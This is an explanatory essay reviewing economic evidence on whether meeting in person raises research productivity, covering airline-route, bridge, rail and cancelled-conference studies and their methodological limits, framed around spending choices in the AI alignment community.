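# Does meeting in person raise research productivity in a small technical field?

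## The question, and why it is hard to measure

Whether meeting in person improves research is a question in the economics of science, which studies how researchers choose their problems and collaborators, and what results from those choices. Economists in this field widely accept that researchers who work near one another tend to collaborate. They have found it much harder to establish whether proximity causes the collaboration, and whether the collaboration increases the amount of good research.

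The answer matters most to people who control budgets, because a small field can spend its money on retreats, conference travel and shared offices or on salaries and computing. A five-day retreat for 80 people also takes 400 working days of researchers' time, close to two years of one person's work. The choice is especially pressing in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended. Its researchers and organisations, with the programmes and venues that serve them (together, the alignment community), cluster in a few places such as Berkeley and London, so anyone who lives elsewhere has to travel, move or go without meeting in person.

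### Kinds of contact

Co-location means working in the same building or city for months or years. A hub is a city, campus or shared office where many researchers in one field work, so joining a hub is one way to become co-located. Temporary co-location means being in the same place for hours or days, as at a conference or retreat. A researcher may also travel to another city to see a collaborator, which makes their joint work easier even if neither meets anyone new.

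These ways of meeting differ greatly in cost, so it matters whether one can replace another. Torre, in *On the Role Played by Temporary Geographical Proximity in Knowledge Transmission*, argues that short or medium-length visits are often enough, because partners need to be close only at certain stages of a project. Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, examine conferences as a possible way to avoid the expense of permanent proximity. If they are right, a field could get much of the benefit of a hub for the cost of travel.

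*How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) also models a trade-off in choosing collaborators. A researcher's best match probably works far away, because there are more potential partners elsewhere than nearby, but working with a distant partner costs more in travel and communication. Cheaper travel makes researchers more likely to choose the better match. The same logic implies that researchers in hubs, who have many colleagues nearby, may settle for a worse match among them.

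### Two ways contact could help

Search costs are the time and effort of finding out who would be a good collaborator. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues) lists what a researcher would want to know about a potential collaborator: whether their skills fill a gap, what currently interests them, what funding and equipment they have access to, whether they have time, and whether the two would get on. A publication list shows little of this. Execution costs are the time and effort of doing joint work once the collaborators have chosen each other, including coordinating, checking on progress, and passing on knowledge that is hard to write down.

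*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018), a study of Paris laboratories that had to move during asbestos removal, works out what search costs and execution costs each predict. Both predict more joint work when contact starts. People who read the same journals and go to the same conferences have mostly met already, so if search costs are the obstacle, the rise should be largest among people who would not otherwise have come across each other. If execution costs are the obstacle, existing partners should gain too, perhaps the most.

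The search-cost and execution-cost accounts give different predictions for what happens when one of two collaborators moves away. On the search-cost account, their joint work should continue more or less as before, because they still know what the other is good at. On the execution-cost account, it should drop fairly soon, because meeting has become harder.

This difference is close to decisive for a retreat, because the in-person contact ends on the last day. If retreats help mainly by lowering search costs, the benefits of one week could last for years. If they help mainly by lowering execution costs, the benefit is roughly what people get done that week, and the field has to keep paying for repeat visits or move people to the same place. Meeting in person lowers both costs, so the practical question is how much of the benefit comes from each.

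The expected effect of contact on the quality of joint work is less clear. Suppose a joint project takes a pair five weeks of effort at a distance and three weeks in the same building. A project worth four weeks of effort to them would go ahead only if they shared a building. It is weaker than the projects they would have done anyway, so it lowers the average. But when working together is easier, people also put more work into each project, which raises quality. Catalini shows that if most ideas are poor and a few are excellent, the extra effort goes disproportionately to the excellent ones. Contact could therefore produce more weak papers and more very good ones while barely changing the average, and an analyst who looked only at average citations would miss this.

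### Selection and the comparison group

Selection is the error of crediting a place or meeting with differences that its participants already had. Suppose a field has ten research groups, two of which publish eight papers a year each while the other eight publish three each. The two productive groups find it easiest to raise money, so only they move to the hub, where they go on publishing eight papers a year each. The hub has added nothing to their output, but a visitor who compares it with everywhere else would conclude that it adds five papers per group per year.

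Meetings have the same problem, since researchers choose whether to apply and organisers choose whom to admit. It also affects pairs, because two people who have already agreed to write a paper together have good reason to sign up for the same workshop. Their paper will then appear after the workshop even though the workshop didn't cause it.

Random assignment would solve this, but few researchers would agree to have their workplace chosen at random. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, which are events outside the researchers' control that change contact for only some of them, such as an airline opening a route or a storm closing a conference. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), a popular account of that year's economics prize, cautions that people can often choose whether to respond to the event, in which case the analysis gives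 the effect only for those whose behaviour changed. A study of cheap flights is about scientists who travel at the low price but would have stayed at home at the high one. They are the right people to study for a funder considering travel grants, but may not be for one considering a hub.

The standard tool for such events is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In a hypothetical case, a burst pipe forces ten groups out of their separate offices and into one shared building, while ten other groups stay where they are.

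| Papers per group per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that moved | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Groups that stayed | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

After the move, the groups that moved produced 1.5 more papers per year than the groups that didn't, but they were already ahead by 1.0 before it. Their output rose by 2.0 papers per year, while the other groups' output also rose, by 1.5. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other groups' rise from theirs: (6.0 − 4.0) − (4.5 − 3.0) = 0.5 papers per group per year.

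That figure is the effect of the move only if the groups that moved would otherwise have gained the same 1.5 papers as the groups that stayed. Researchers usually call this condition "parallel trends", as in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026). Nobody can observe it directly, but researchers can check whether the two sets of groups had similar trends in output in earlier years. Chai and Freeman make the same check for conference-goers, after pairing them with similar scientists who did not attend, because two people with equal records today may have records that are growing at different rates.

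Even after that check, the estimate depends on judgement. The calculation above assumes equal growth in the number of papers, but both rows of the table grew by exactly half, so an analyst who expected equal percentage growth would put the effect of the move at zero. Baker and colleagues also require that the event has no effect before it happens. Planned meetings can easily violate this requirement. People who know they will see each other in June may put off starting a project in March, which lowers the "before" figure and makes the meeting look more effective than it was.

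### From a new pair to a more productive field

Even a sound comparison yields an effect only on whatever the researcher chose to count. The possible outcomes form a ladder:

1. A pair works together, for instance by applying for a grant.
2. A joint paper appears.
3. Other researchers cite it.
4. A person's total output rises.
5. The field's output rises.

A funder cares about the fifth rung, but evidence is easiest to collect on the first. There, researchers estimate a pair-level effect, which is a change in how often two given people or laboratories work together.

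Pair-level effects mean little without the baseline rate, which is how often the outcome occurs without the contact being studied. This rate is very low for pairs. In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues at Harvard Medical School, 0.16 per cent of the pairs placed in separate rooms went on to apply for a grant together. Eighty people make 80 × 79 ÷ 2 = 3,160 pairs, so at that rate about five joint applications would happen anyway. A meeting that doubled the rate would add about five more, and it is this number, rather than the doubling, that can be compared with the cost of the meeting.

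Counts of projects, papers and citations can each misstate research productivity. Some projects never become papers. Citations depend partly on who has heard of a paper, so a workshop where 80 people hear about it can raise its citations without improving it.

The larger difficulty is displacement, in which new collaborations replace others that would have happened. Say Ana meets Ben at a retreat, and they write a paper in the months that Ana would otherwise have spent on a paper with Chen. A pair-level study counts this as a success because Ana and Ben have gone from no papers together to one. But Ana's output is the same as it would have been without the retreat, and Chen has one fewer paper. The retreat may still have been worthwhile if Ben was the better partner, but a pair-level count can't show whether he was.

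Scientists with many coauthors publish more, but this is weak evidence that collaboration raises output. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) give two possible explanations in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*. Collaborators may raise output by sharing labour, equipment and expertise, or productive scientists may become well known and attract collaborators. Both could be true at once. A funder who creates new coauthorships gets more research only to the extent that the first explanation holds.

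A rise in each person's output also does not guarantee a rise in the field's output. If two researchers who each wrote one paper a year alone start writing two a year together, each person's count doubles, but the field still produces two papers a year.

A difference-in-differences estimate can also count displacement as a gain. In the burst pipe example, every group might have gained 1.75 papers even if the pipe had not burst. The groups in the shared building might also have dropped some of their joint work with groups outside it, so that each group that moved gained 0.25 papers and each group that stayed lost 0.25. The groups that moved would then end at 4.0 + 1.75 + 0.25 = 6.0, and the groups that stayed would end at 3.0 + 1.75 − 0.25 = 4.5. These numbers match the table, so the estimate is still 0.5, even though the move added no papers to the field as a whole.

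Baker and colleagues state the assumption that an event affecting one unit does not change the outcomes of others. That assumption fails here because the field is small enough for everyone to be a potential collaborator of everyone else. *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, calls for comparing a proposal with what would happen if current arrangements continued, and for considering its effects on people outside the target group. For a retreat, that includes the effects on people who did not attend.

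### What paper and citation counts leave out

Most studies of research contact rely on publication records, which are cheap to obtain, go back decades and cover thousands of people, but include only work that researchers finished and published. Catalini points out that projects scientists abandon don't appear in these records, so studies will tend to understate how many weak projects begin because of contact. Slides on the Innovation Growth Lab website divide the path from idea to citation into ten steps and list open questions about them, including how many collaborations fail to form, what happens to null results and how many papers stall during writing. Publication records also often omit software, internal reports and blog posts, which matters more in some fields than in others.

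Author lists are a rough guide to who did what. Frota and colleagues note that their data count everyone listed on a paper, whatever their role. In their work on travel, Catalini and colleagues credit a paper to every pair of faculty members on it, so a paper by five professors counts as ten collaborations. Economists also use patent citations to trace knowledge from one inventor to another, but Clancy, in *Proximity*, calls them "a pretty imperfect measure". Patent examiners add many of these citations, so a citation doesn't necessarily mean that the inventor knew of the earlier work.

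These gaps can hide benefits as easily as failures. Someone who learns over dinner that another group has already tried an idea, and that it does not work, may save a year. That person's output over the next few years may well be higher, but the benefit does not register on the first three rungs of the ladder because no new pair forms and no joint paper appears.

A change of direction is even harder to see in a count of papers. Catalini opens with the economist Robert Solow, who recalled that having an office near Paul Samuelson's, and liking him, had "a major influence on the direction my career took". Solow had been heading for statistics and probability models. He would presumably have published plenty of papers there too, so a count of his output would look much the same. To detect such shifts, Catalini compares the keywords and references in two laboratories' separate papers, excluding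 any they wrote together, to see whether they grow more alike. This picks up influence that coauthorship misses. It doesn't show whether the influence was good for the science, since two groups that grow alike may have learned from each other or may have stopped trying different things.

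## Studies of cheaper travel

A new airline route makes it cheaper for scientists in the two cities to meet, and the airline almost certainly did not choose the route with their research in mind. Catalini and colleagues used this to test whether pairs of American chemists wrote more papers together once Southwest Airlines, the country's largest low-cost carrier, connected their cities as it expanded in the 1990s and 2000s.

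### Southwest Airlines and American chemists

The chemists' names come from the American Chemical Society's directories of university faculty for 1991 to 2013, which list more than 20,000 people. Catalini and colleagues matched the names to papers in over 200 chemistry journals, and matched each university to the airports within 50 miles. The directories also record who was still working in a given year. With publication records alone, it would be hard to tell whether a chemist had retired or had stopped collaborating.

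Of the roughly 200 million possible pairs among 20,000 people, only 15,244 wrote a paper together during the study. Excluding colleagues in the same department left 8,311 pairs. For 1,158 of these, Southwest began flying between the two scientists' cities during the study. The researchers then dropped pairs less than 200 miles apart, pairs in which someone changed universities at about the time Southwest arrived, and routes that Southwest abandoned within two years. That left 758 pairs, involving 845 people, on 413 new routes. Most of these pairs wrote only one paper together in about 17 years.

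When Southwest began flying a route, fares fell by 17 to 19 per cent and the number of passengers rose by about 56 per cent. Journeys did not get shorter and direct flights did not become more common, so the main change was the price.

To estimate the effect on joint papers, the researchers used a Poisson regression, a method suited to small counts that are usually zero. It is a form of difference-in-differences. Written out for scientists i and j in year t, it is:

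expected joint papers (i, j, t) = exp[ β × After(i, j, t) + μ(t) + γ(i, j) ]

"After" is 1 once Southwest connects the pair and 0 before. The pair effect γ accounts for anything about two people that stays the same over time, such as how well they get on, and the year effect μ accounts for changes that affect everyone, such as the spread of email. These terms are inside an exponential, so their effects multiply. A pair's expected rate is its usual rate, scaled for the year and multiplied by exp(β) once Southwest has arrived. Pairs who never wrote together drop out because their usual rate is zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

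The estimate of β is 0.505, and exp(0.505) is 1.66, so pairs wrote about 66 per cent more joint papers after Southwest arrived. The standard error is 0.121, which gives a 95 per cent interval from 31 to 110 per cent. The average pair wrote about 0.1 joint papers a year, so the gain is about 0.07 papers per pair per year, or one extra paper about every 15 years. A simpler regression in Catalini and colleagues' appendix estimates the number of extra papers rather than the percentage increase, and gives 0.05 per pair per year.

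Many accounts give the effect as 50 per cent. *Did Cheaper Flights Change the Direction of Science?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2016), an earlier version of the study, reported a coefficient of 0.482 and described it as a 50 per cent increase. A small coefficient can be read as a percentage (0.05 is about 5 per cent), but 0.482 means 62 per cent. The 50 per cent figure spread through *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the study as a working paper. A footnote to the final version still uses it, multiplying 0.05 extra papers per pair per year by 750 pairs and 10 years to get 375 extra papers. At 66 per cent the total would be nearer 500. The researchers describe their total as small beside all the joint papers that chemistry faculty wrote in the period.

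### How well the estimate holds up

Joint papers were not already rising before Southwest's first flight, as they should have been if the airline had chosen growing cities where collaboration would have increased anyway. The coefficient for the year before entry is 0.078, with a standard error twice that size. The effect also vanished when the researchers gave each pair a random false date of entry.

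They ran the same regression on routes that Southwest opened and soon withdrew, and found an effect close to zero. This check is fairly weak because it covers only 171 pairs, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 36 per cent to a rise of 48 per cent. Nearly all of these routes also closed in the year they opened, so few chemists would have had time to use them.

Another worry is that the sample contains only people who collaborated at some point. Catalini and colleagues therefore added a random tenth of the pairs who never did, and compared pairs of universities instead of pairs of individuals. The estimate fell to 0.337, which corresponds to a rise of 40 per cent, and remained statistically significant. The percentages are similar, but the absolute gain of 0.07 papers a year applies only to the small minority of pairs who ever worked together, and the gain for two chemists picked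 at random is practically zero.

I think the most persuasive evidence for a causal effect would be a larger response where the fare cut mattered more.

The appendix has several results that growth in the cities would not obviously produce. Partners more than 2,000 miles apart wrote 148 per cent more papers together, while those less than 1,000 miles apart showed no clear change. The rise was 87 per cent where Southwest was the first low-cost airline on the route, and a statistically uncertain 34 per cent where another low-cost airline was already flying. It was also larger for universities close to the airport.

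The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Leaving out the 26 pairs who wrote more than two papers together in any one year cuts the estimate from 66 to 36 per cent. Judging by the fare data, a typical ticket cost about $230, so the saving was around $40, while the chemists' departments spent an average of $280,000 per faculty member on research each year. It is strange that such a small saving would matter so much. Perhaps travel money is scarce even in well-funded laboratories, but the response in departments with small budgets, though larger, was not significantly different from the response elsewhere. The study also has no record of which chemists flew, so the claim that lower fares led to more papers through more meetings is an inference.

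### Existing and new collaborators

Lower fares should mainly reduce the cost of carrying out a collaboration rather than help researchers find collaborators, because travellers must already know whom to visit. The results of Catalini and colleagues are consistent with this. They split their sample into 66 pairs who published together both before and after Southwest arrived and 692 pairs who did so only before or only after. Joint papers rose by 124 per cent among the 66 continuing pairs and by 51 per cent among the rest.

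The split exaggerates the difference, though, because it depends on what happened after the flights began. Pairs who worked together before Southwest arrived and then stopped count among the 692, so the continuing group contains no partnerships that ended. The positive result for the 692 still means that more partnerships started than stopped.

The timing also suggests that much of the early gain came from projects that were already under way. Joint papers were up by about 62 per cent in the year of entry. Chemistry journals publish quickly, typically 3 to 10 months after submission, but two people who first met in March would rarely have run the experiments, written the paper and published it by December.

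### A model of local and distant co-authors

Catalini and colleagues model how a scientist chooses between a local and a distant co-author. The scientist has an idea of quality q and puts effort e into it. The project succeeds with probability p, which is higher when the co-author is a good match, so its expected value is p × q × e. Effort also reduces the payoff, and each additional unit reduces it by more than the last. With a local co-author the reduction is αe²/2, where α sets how quickly it rises, and the best choice of effort gives a payoff of (pq)²/(2α).

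Distance raises the cost of effort, and travel reduces it. If t is the amount of travel, from 0 to 1, effort costs αe²/(1 + t), which falls from twice the local cost at t = 0 to the local cost at t = 1. Travel itself costs βt², where a lower β means cheaper travel (this β is unrelated to the one in the regression). The best amount of travel is t = (pq)²/(8αβ), which gives a payoff of (pq)²/(4α) × (1 + t/2).

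It follows that a distant co-author is worthwhile only if they are better than the local one. Suppose α is 1, the idea has quality 2, and the chance of success is 50 per cent with a local colleague and 65 per cent with someone across the country. The local project has a payoff of 0.50. With β at 1, the distant project has a payoff of 0.47, so the scientist chooses the local one. If β falls to 0.5, the distant project involves twice as much travel and its payoff rises to 0.51, so the scientist chooses it instead. In the full model, the scientist finds a better match far away only with probability z, and otherwise gets someone as good as the local colleague.

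The researchers therefore predict that cheaper travel will help most when well-matched partners are scarce nearby, when the idea is good, and when the project is novel or crosses disciplines, since the right partner matters more for such work.

Two simplifications limit what the model can show about research productivity. It assumes that scientists already know of everyone they might work with, which leaves out the search for partners. It also assumes that anyone they invite will accept, and ignores what the invited person would otherwise have done. A new partnership in the model therefore never displaces another paper by the invited partner, so we cannot use it to tell whether cheaper travel raises a field's output.

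Some of the predictions are also not independent of the data. The researchers explain that they found the main effect first, then built the model, then gathered further data on novelty and equipment. The 2016 version has no model but already includes the stronger results for productive scientists, for partners from different subfields and for papers weighted by citations. Only the results on novelty and equipment test predictions whose outcomes the researchers did not already know.

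### Who responded, and with what kind of work

Scientists who published more than their department's average responded most to cheaper flights. Joint papers rose by 137 per cent when both members of a pair were above average and by 76 per cent when only one was. When neither was, the rise was 26 per cent and could easily be due to chance. Catalini and colleagues take this to mean that cheap flights help talented people who lack equally good colleagues nearby. However, they compare each scientist with their own department, so the leading chemist in an excellent department counts the same as the leading chemist in a weak one.

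Some of the new papers with distant coauthors replaced papers with local ones. Chemists in pairs where both were above average wrote about half as many papers with less productive local colleagues. The less productive chemists wrote somewhat more with one another. This shift may be good for science if the distant partners were better matches, but the rise in distant papers overstates the gain.

Pairs of men wrote 79 per cent more papers together, while pairs that included a woman wrote 6 per cent more. The researchers suggest that women may have had less freedom to travel. Only 118 pairs included a woman, and the interval for their estimate ranges from a 44 per cent fall to a near doubling, so it would be wrong to conclude that women did not benefit. Pairs of chemists who were both under 50 wrote 122 per cent more papers together, compared with 42 per cent more for other pairs.

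The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on quantity. In years when a pair published together, their papers received about 52 per cent more citations after Southwest arrived, but this estimate is based on 189 pairs and its interval includes zero. A larger dataset, covering chemistry collaborations between pairs of American regions, allows a better test. Joint papers rose by 23 per cent and citation-weighted papers by 27 per cent, which implies only about 3 per cent more citations per paper.

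To measure novelty, the researchers looked for keywords that were new to chemistry or about to become popular. Both became more common in the pairs' papers, but the increases were barely distinguishable from chance, and keywords new to a subfield did not become more common. The regional data give stronger evidence, with novel papers up by 44 per cent. Gains were also larger for partners from different subfields of chemistry (95 per cent) than for partners from the same one (40 per cent). Papers that relied on specialised equipment increased strongly too, so chemists may have been flying to use each other's machines.

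### Mathematicians and other fields

Mathematicians have little equipment to share. Catalini and colleagues sampled American mathematicians who had supervised at least one doctoral student, and inferred their locations from the universities that awarded their students' degrees. Southwest Airlines connected 431 pairs who wrote at least one paper together between 1993 and 2012.

For mathematicians, the coefficient is 0.247, which means 28 per cent more joint papers (NBER's summary again misreads the coefficient as 25 per cent). The 95 per cent interval runs from 1 to 63 per cent, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with one as large as the chemists'. Mathematicians also wrote fewer papers together to begin with, about 0.05 per pair per year. A 28 per cent rise adds 0.014 papers per pair per year, or one about every 70 years.

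As in chemistry, the response was clearest, at 45 per cent, among pairs in which both members were more productive than their local colleagues. Pairs with only one such member showed no change, although they responded strongly in chemistry. Working in different subfields also made no detectable difference, which supports the idea that access to equipment explains part of the chemists' response. Talking is the most likely reason the mathematicians still came together, but the evidence is a single estimate that is only just statistically significant.

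For biology, physics and engineering, the researchers had papers but no lists of faculty, so they compared pairs of regions. The 2020 version, unlike the 2016 one, allows each region to have its own growth trend.

| Field | Rise in joint papers, no regional trends (2016) | Rise with regional trends (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 136% | 64% |
| Engineering | 64% | 27% |
| Chemistry | 44% | 17% |
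| Physics | 29% | 15% |

Allowing for trends removes at least about half of each effect, which suggests that Southwest tended to arrive in places where research was already growing. The estimates for individual chemists are less prone to this problem, because they are based on the same people over time and do not rise just because a university hires more chemists. Even so, the gap between 17 per cent for regions and 66 per cent for pairs is a reason to treat the larger figure with caution.

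### Bridges, jets and high-speed trains

Other researchers have studied changes that made travel faster, not just cheaper. In *The Geography of Knowledge Production*, Bernard, Moxnes and Saito (2025) examine the bridges that connected Shikoku, one of Japan's four main islands, to Honshu, the largest. Before the first bridge opened in 1988, people could cross only by ferry or plane. Two more opened in 1998 and 1999. The three bridges cut the average crossing time from about three hours to just over one, according to slides from the same project (Bernard, Moxnes and Saito, 2020).

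A study of Japanese patents compared inventors for whom the 1998 and 1999 bridges saved a lot of time with inventors for whom they saved little. Those near the bridges began to work with co-inventors who were more productive and lived further away, while their teams stayed about the same size. Inventors on Shikoku dropped some of their partners on the island, and the share of their co-inventors who lived there fell by 7 percentage points. The productive chemists likewise replaced local colleagues with distant ones.

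The arrival of passenger jets was a larger shock. In *The Creation and Diffusion of Knowledge*, Pauly and Stipanicic (2024) digitised American flight schedules from 1951 to 1966, when travel time between places more than 2,000 kilometres apart fell by 41 per cent. They estimate that faster travel explains 33 per cent of the growth in patent citations between places over the period, and that the spread of knowledge led to more new patents. In a later version (2025), they put the figure at 30 per cent and find that innovation shifted towards the South and West. Citations track the spread of ideas between people who never become co-authors, which the Southwest study does not measure.

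In China, Ma and Huang (2024) estimate that new direct flights raised academic collaboration between the places they connected by at least 11 per cent, and high-speed rail by at least 33 per cent. Flights helped mostly over medium and long distances and trains over short and medium ones. Duke Kunshan University's *Research reveals innovation impact of high speed rail* describes a study in which universities and companies collaborated more after a high-speed line opened, especially when they were relatively far apart.

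Studies of different countries and kinds of transport agree, so the Southwest result is unlikely to be peculiar to one airline. But a railway or a bridge also carries customers, job applicants and goods. A company that wins new customers across a bridge may hire more inventors and file more patents even if its inventors never meet a new colleague. Cheaper fares on existing routes are a narrower change, though they too affect everyone who flies.

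### Whether people produced more in total

Chemists could write more joint papers without producing more research overall. The final version of the Southwest study does not estimate each chemist's total output. The closest estimate is in the 2016 version, where Catalini and colleagues found that the publications that members of each pair wrote without each other rose by about 12 per cent after Southwest arrived. If the new joint papers had simply displaced other work, these other publications should have fallen.

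This result is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the paper defines the measure in two ways. A note defines it as everything the two scientists published apart from their joint papers, while the main text describes it as work with distant co-authors whose routes Southwest did not serve. By the first definition, total output per person rose. By the second, the measure leaves out local collaborations, where the later version found some displacement.

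The final version raises a different doubt, because the chemists' joint papers with colleagues in their own departments also rose by about 10 per cent overall, despite the fall among the most productive. Each pair had 1.8 such papers a year between them, so the rise was 0.18 papers a year, more than twice the gain in papers that the pair wrote together. Cheap flights might have caused this rise if visits gave people ideas that they then pursued at home. The rise could also have occurred because Southwest arrived as these departments were becoming more productive for other reasons.

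Research on high-speed rail gives some evidence of a gain in productivity. In *The Role of Transportation Speed in Facilitating High Skilled Teamwork*, Dong, Zheng and Kahn (2018) studied papers and citations as China's network connected secondary cities to the large cities with the best universities. They report in the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Transportation speed matters* (2018), that "co-authors' productivity rises" and that new pairs form. The first finding is about more than the number of partnerships, but the abstract doesn't specify whether the rise is in each person's total output or in what the co-authors wrote together.

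Even where innovation rises, collaboration may not be the main reason. *The construction of high-speed railway and urban innovation capacity* (2022) examines less-developed Chinese cities that gained a rail link to more developed ones. Innovation in those cities improved significantly, but additional research collaboration accounted for only 2 to 12 per cent of the improvement.

The Japanese bridges provide the best evidence on individuals. Bernard and colleagues measured all of an inventor's patents, weighted by citations, including solo patents and those with old partners. Relative to the typical inventor, those who gained the most from the bridges had about 10 per cent more output on this measure than they would otherwise have had. On a simple count of patents, the gain was about 4 per cent. Each inventor gets full credit for every patent, so larger teams could have inflated these figures,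 but team size did not change.

Better partners are the natural explanation, which the slides sum up as "Work with people smarter than you," but they can't explain the gains near the 1988 bridge. Inventors there also became more productive, even though their co-inventors were no better than before.

The study compares inventors with one another, so displacement may also have inflated its estimates. For the same reason, the estimates cannot show whether Japan as a whole produced more. In 2020 the researchers listed the effect on "left behind inventors" as a question they had not yet answered.

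## Studies of cancelled and missed meetings

Cheaper flights mostly help researchers who already know whom they want to visit. Conferences also introduce strangers, but attendees choose to go, so comparing them with people who stayed at home risks selection bias. In August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching, so people who had planned to attend could not. The full programme was already public, which let economists look up who would have taken part.

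### The hurricane and the comparison meeting

Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, counted how many people on that programme later wrote papers together. For comparison they used the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association. The two meetings are the largest in the field, and both run for four days, with panels that usually have four papers, a chair and discussants. The Midwest meeting takes place in April, so the storm could not have affected who attended in 2012.

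The data cover both meetings from 2009 to 2012 and include 17,467 academics. A collaboration counts if the pair posted a joint working paper one to three years after the meeting, or published a joint article in a two-year window that began two to three years after it. Papers that appeared sooner were probably well under way before the meeting. To measure new work, Campos and colleagues also left out pairs who were due to present a paper together. They used difference-in-differences to compare the change in collaboration at the cancelled meeting with the change at the Midwest meeting, allowing for each person's usual tendency to collaborate.

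Because the cancellation came so late, the presenters had already written their papers and prepared their talks. The estimates therefore leave out any benefit of having a deadline.

In 2012 the association also called off the job interviews that normally run alongside the meeting, but the share of candidates who found academic posts that year was the same as in the years before and after. The New Orleans meeting had also faced a boycott campaign because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages. Only 30 of the 1,109 academics who signed the petition registered for the meeting. The boycotters' absence would bias the results if they were unusually keen collaborators or had gone to the Midwest meeting instead, but Campos and colleagues found no sign of either.

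### How many collaborations were lost

The cancellation lowered a person's chance of later writing with someone else on the programme by 2.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.7 to 4.1). The programme listed 4,203 people, so about 100 of them missed out on such a collaboration.

Accounts of the study give the effect as either 16 or 18 per cent. Across all eight meetings, 15.6 per cent of participants later wrote with another participant, and subtracting 2.4 points leaves 13.2 per cent. The fall from 15.6 to 13.2 is about 16 per cent, and the reverse is a rise of 18 per cent, though the 2017 working-paper version of *Lost in the Storm* gives 18 per cent as the fall. The 15.6 per cent includes the Midwest meetings, so neither rate is the actual one for the cancelled meeting. The American association's own average was 17.0 per cent, which would make the fall nearer 14 per cent.

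Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) reported that the storm led to the loss of 76 joint papers, because participants should have produced 624 but published only 548. In the journal article, the 76 are pairs of co-authors. One paper can contain several pairs, so the number of lost papers could be smaller. The 76 comes from a simple comparison of averages. With controls for the pair's publication records and other characteristics, Campos and colleagues' estimate works out at about 65 pairs, with an interval from roughly zero to 130.

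Even at 76, the meeting would have produced only one additional pair for every 55 people on the programme.

### Which collaborations were lost

Programmes do not show which co-author of a joint paper planned to travel. Campos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for "sure participants", the 69 per cent of people who were chairs, discussants or sole authors.

| Later wrote with another participant who was... | Usual share of people | Change, everyone (points) | Change, sure participants (points) |
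|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 15.6% | −2.4* | −2.4* |
| At the same institution | 5.8% | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| At a different institution | 12.1% | −2.2* | −2.7* |
| Presenting in the same theme | 4.9% | −2.5* | −1.2 |
| Presenting in a different theme | 12.8% | −1.2 | −1.9 |
| An existing co-author | 3.4% | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| A new co-author | 14.1% | −1.9* | −1.6 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.*

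The loss of collaborations between institutions is the most reliable of these results. It is also expected, since colleagues in the same department can meet at any time. The result for themes is less reliable. Among everyone on the programme, the cancellation halved the chance of writing with someone who worked on a similar topic, but the effect is smaller and uncertain among those most likely to have attended.

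Campos and colleagues suggest that conferences mainly help people find new co-authors. The table gives little support for this, because the proportional fall was about the same for existing co-authors (15 per cent) as for new ones (13 per cent). They also left out pairs who were due to present together, which removed many of the people for whom a meeting would have made joint work easier to carry out.

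Some evidence suggests that the lost collaborations were good ones. When two people on the cancelled programme published together, their article appeared in a journal ranked about five places lower, on a list of 149, than the comparison meetings would predict. It was also 9 percentage points less likely to be in the top quarter of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal's articles. The pair-level estimates imply about 50 fewer pairs with a joint article and nearly 60 fewer with one in a top-quarter journal, so top-quarter journals account for the whole net loss.

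This could mean that participants missed out on better partners, or that existing partners did worse work because they couldn't talk in person. To separate these explanations, Campos and colleagues looked at joint papers already on the programme. If talking in person improves a paper, the storm should have most harmed papers with two authors due to attend. They found no such difference, but only 206 of these papers had been published, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

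Their other evidence for better matching comes from how likely a person's co-authors are to have written with each other. This likelihood usually falls over time, and the decline was smallest after the cancelled meeting. Their index of it fell by 0.030 for the 2012 group and by 0.039 for the 2011 group. But at the Midwest meeting, which no storm disrupted, it fell by 0.022 for the 2010 group and by 0.043 for the 2011 group. Ordinary year-to-year variation is therefore larger than the difference they attribute to the storm.

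### Citations to the papers on the programme

The cancellation also left about 3,000 papers unpresented. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, De Leon and McQuillin (2020) used the cancellation to estimate how presenting a paper affects its citations. They collected 29,142 papers from the same eight meetings, but the citation results use only about half of them: all 12,070 from the American association and a random sample of 3,074 from the Midwest one.

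In the study of the cancelled meeting, the main estimate is that presenting a paper raises its chance of being cited at least once within four years by 5.7 percentage points. Of the papers on the cancelled programme, 14.5 per cent had been cited by then, so the meeting would have raised the share to about 20 per cent.

The size of the effect depends on the method. At two years it is about 3 points in de Leon and McQuillin's main analysis and 8 points when they compare papers by the same author. When they restrict the main analysis to closely matched papers, they cannot distinguish the two-year effect from zero. They also find no clear effect at four years on the chance of reaching five citations, so the evidence is mainly about papers that go from no citations to one or two.

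Less established authors lost most from the cancellation. It reduced the chance of a first citation for authors with no previous publications and for those outside the top 100 institutions. Authors with one or two earlier publications became less likely to reach five or ten citations. Authors at the top ten institutions had no clear loss.

De Leon and McQuillin consider two mechanisms. One is "maturation", in which comments and encouragement help the author improve or finish the paper. The other is "advertisement", in which more people learn that the paper exists. The chance of a citation from people who would have been at the conference and the chance of one from outsiders both fell by roughly 45 per cent. This suggests maturation, especially for newer authors, because if advertisement were the main mechanism, most of the lost citations should have been from people who would have attended.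 Established authors mainly lost citations from others in their own session, which looks more like advertisement.

### Better research or more visible research

Maturation includes making a paper public as well as improving it. Two years after the storm, papers from the cancelled meeting were 5 to 16 percentage points less likely to appear on Google Scholar, depending on the method. Few people will cite a paper they can't find, so much of the drop in citations may come from papers that their authors abandoned or never posted.

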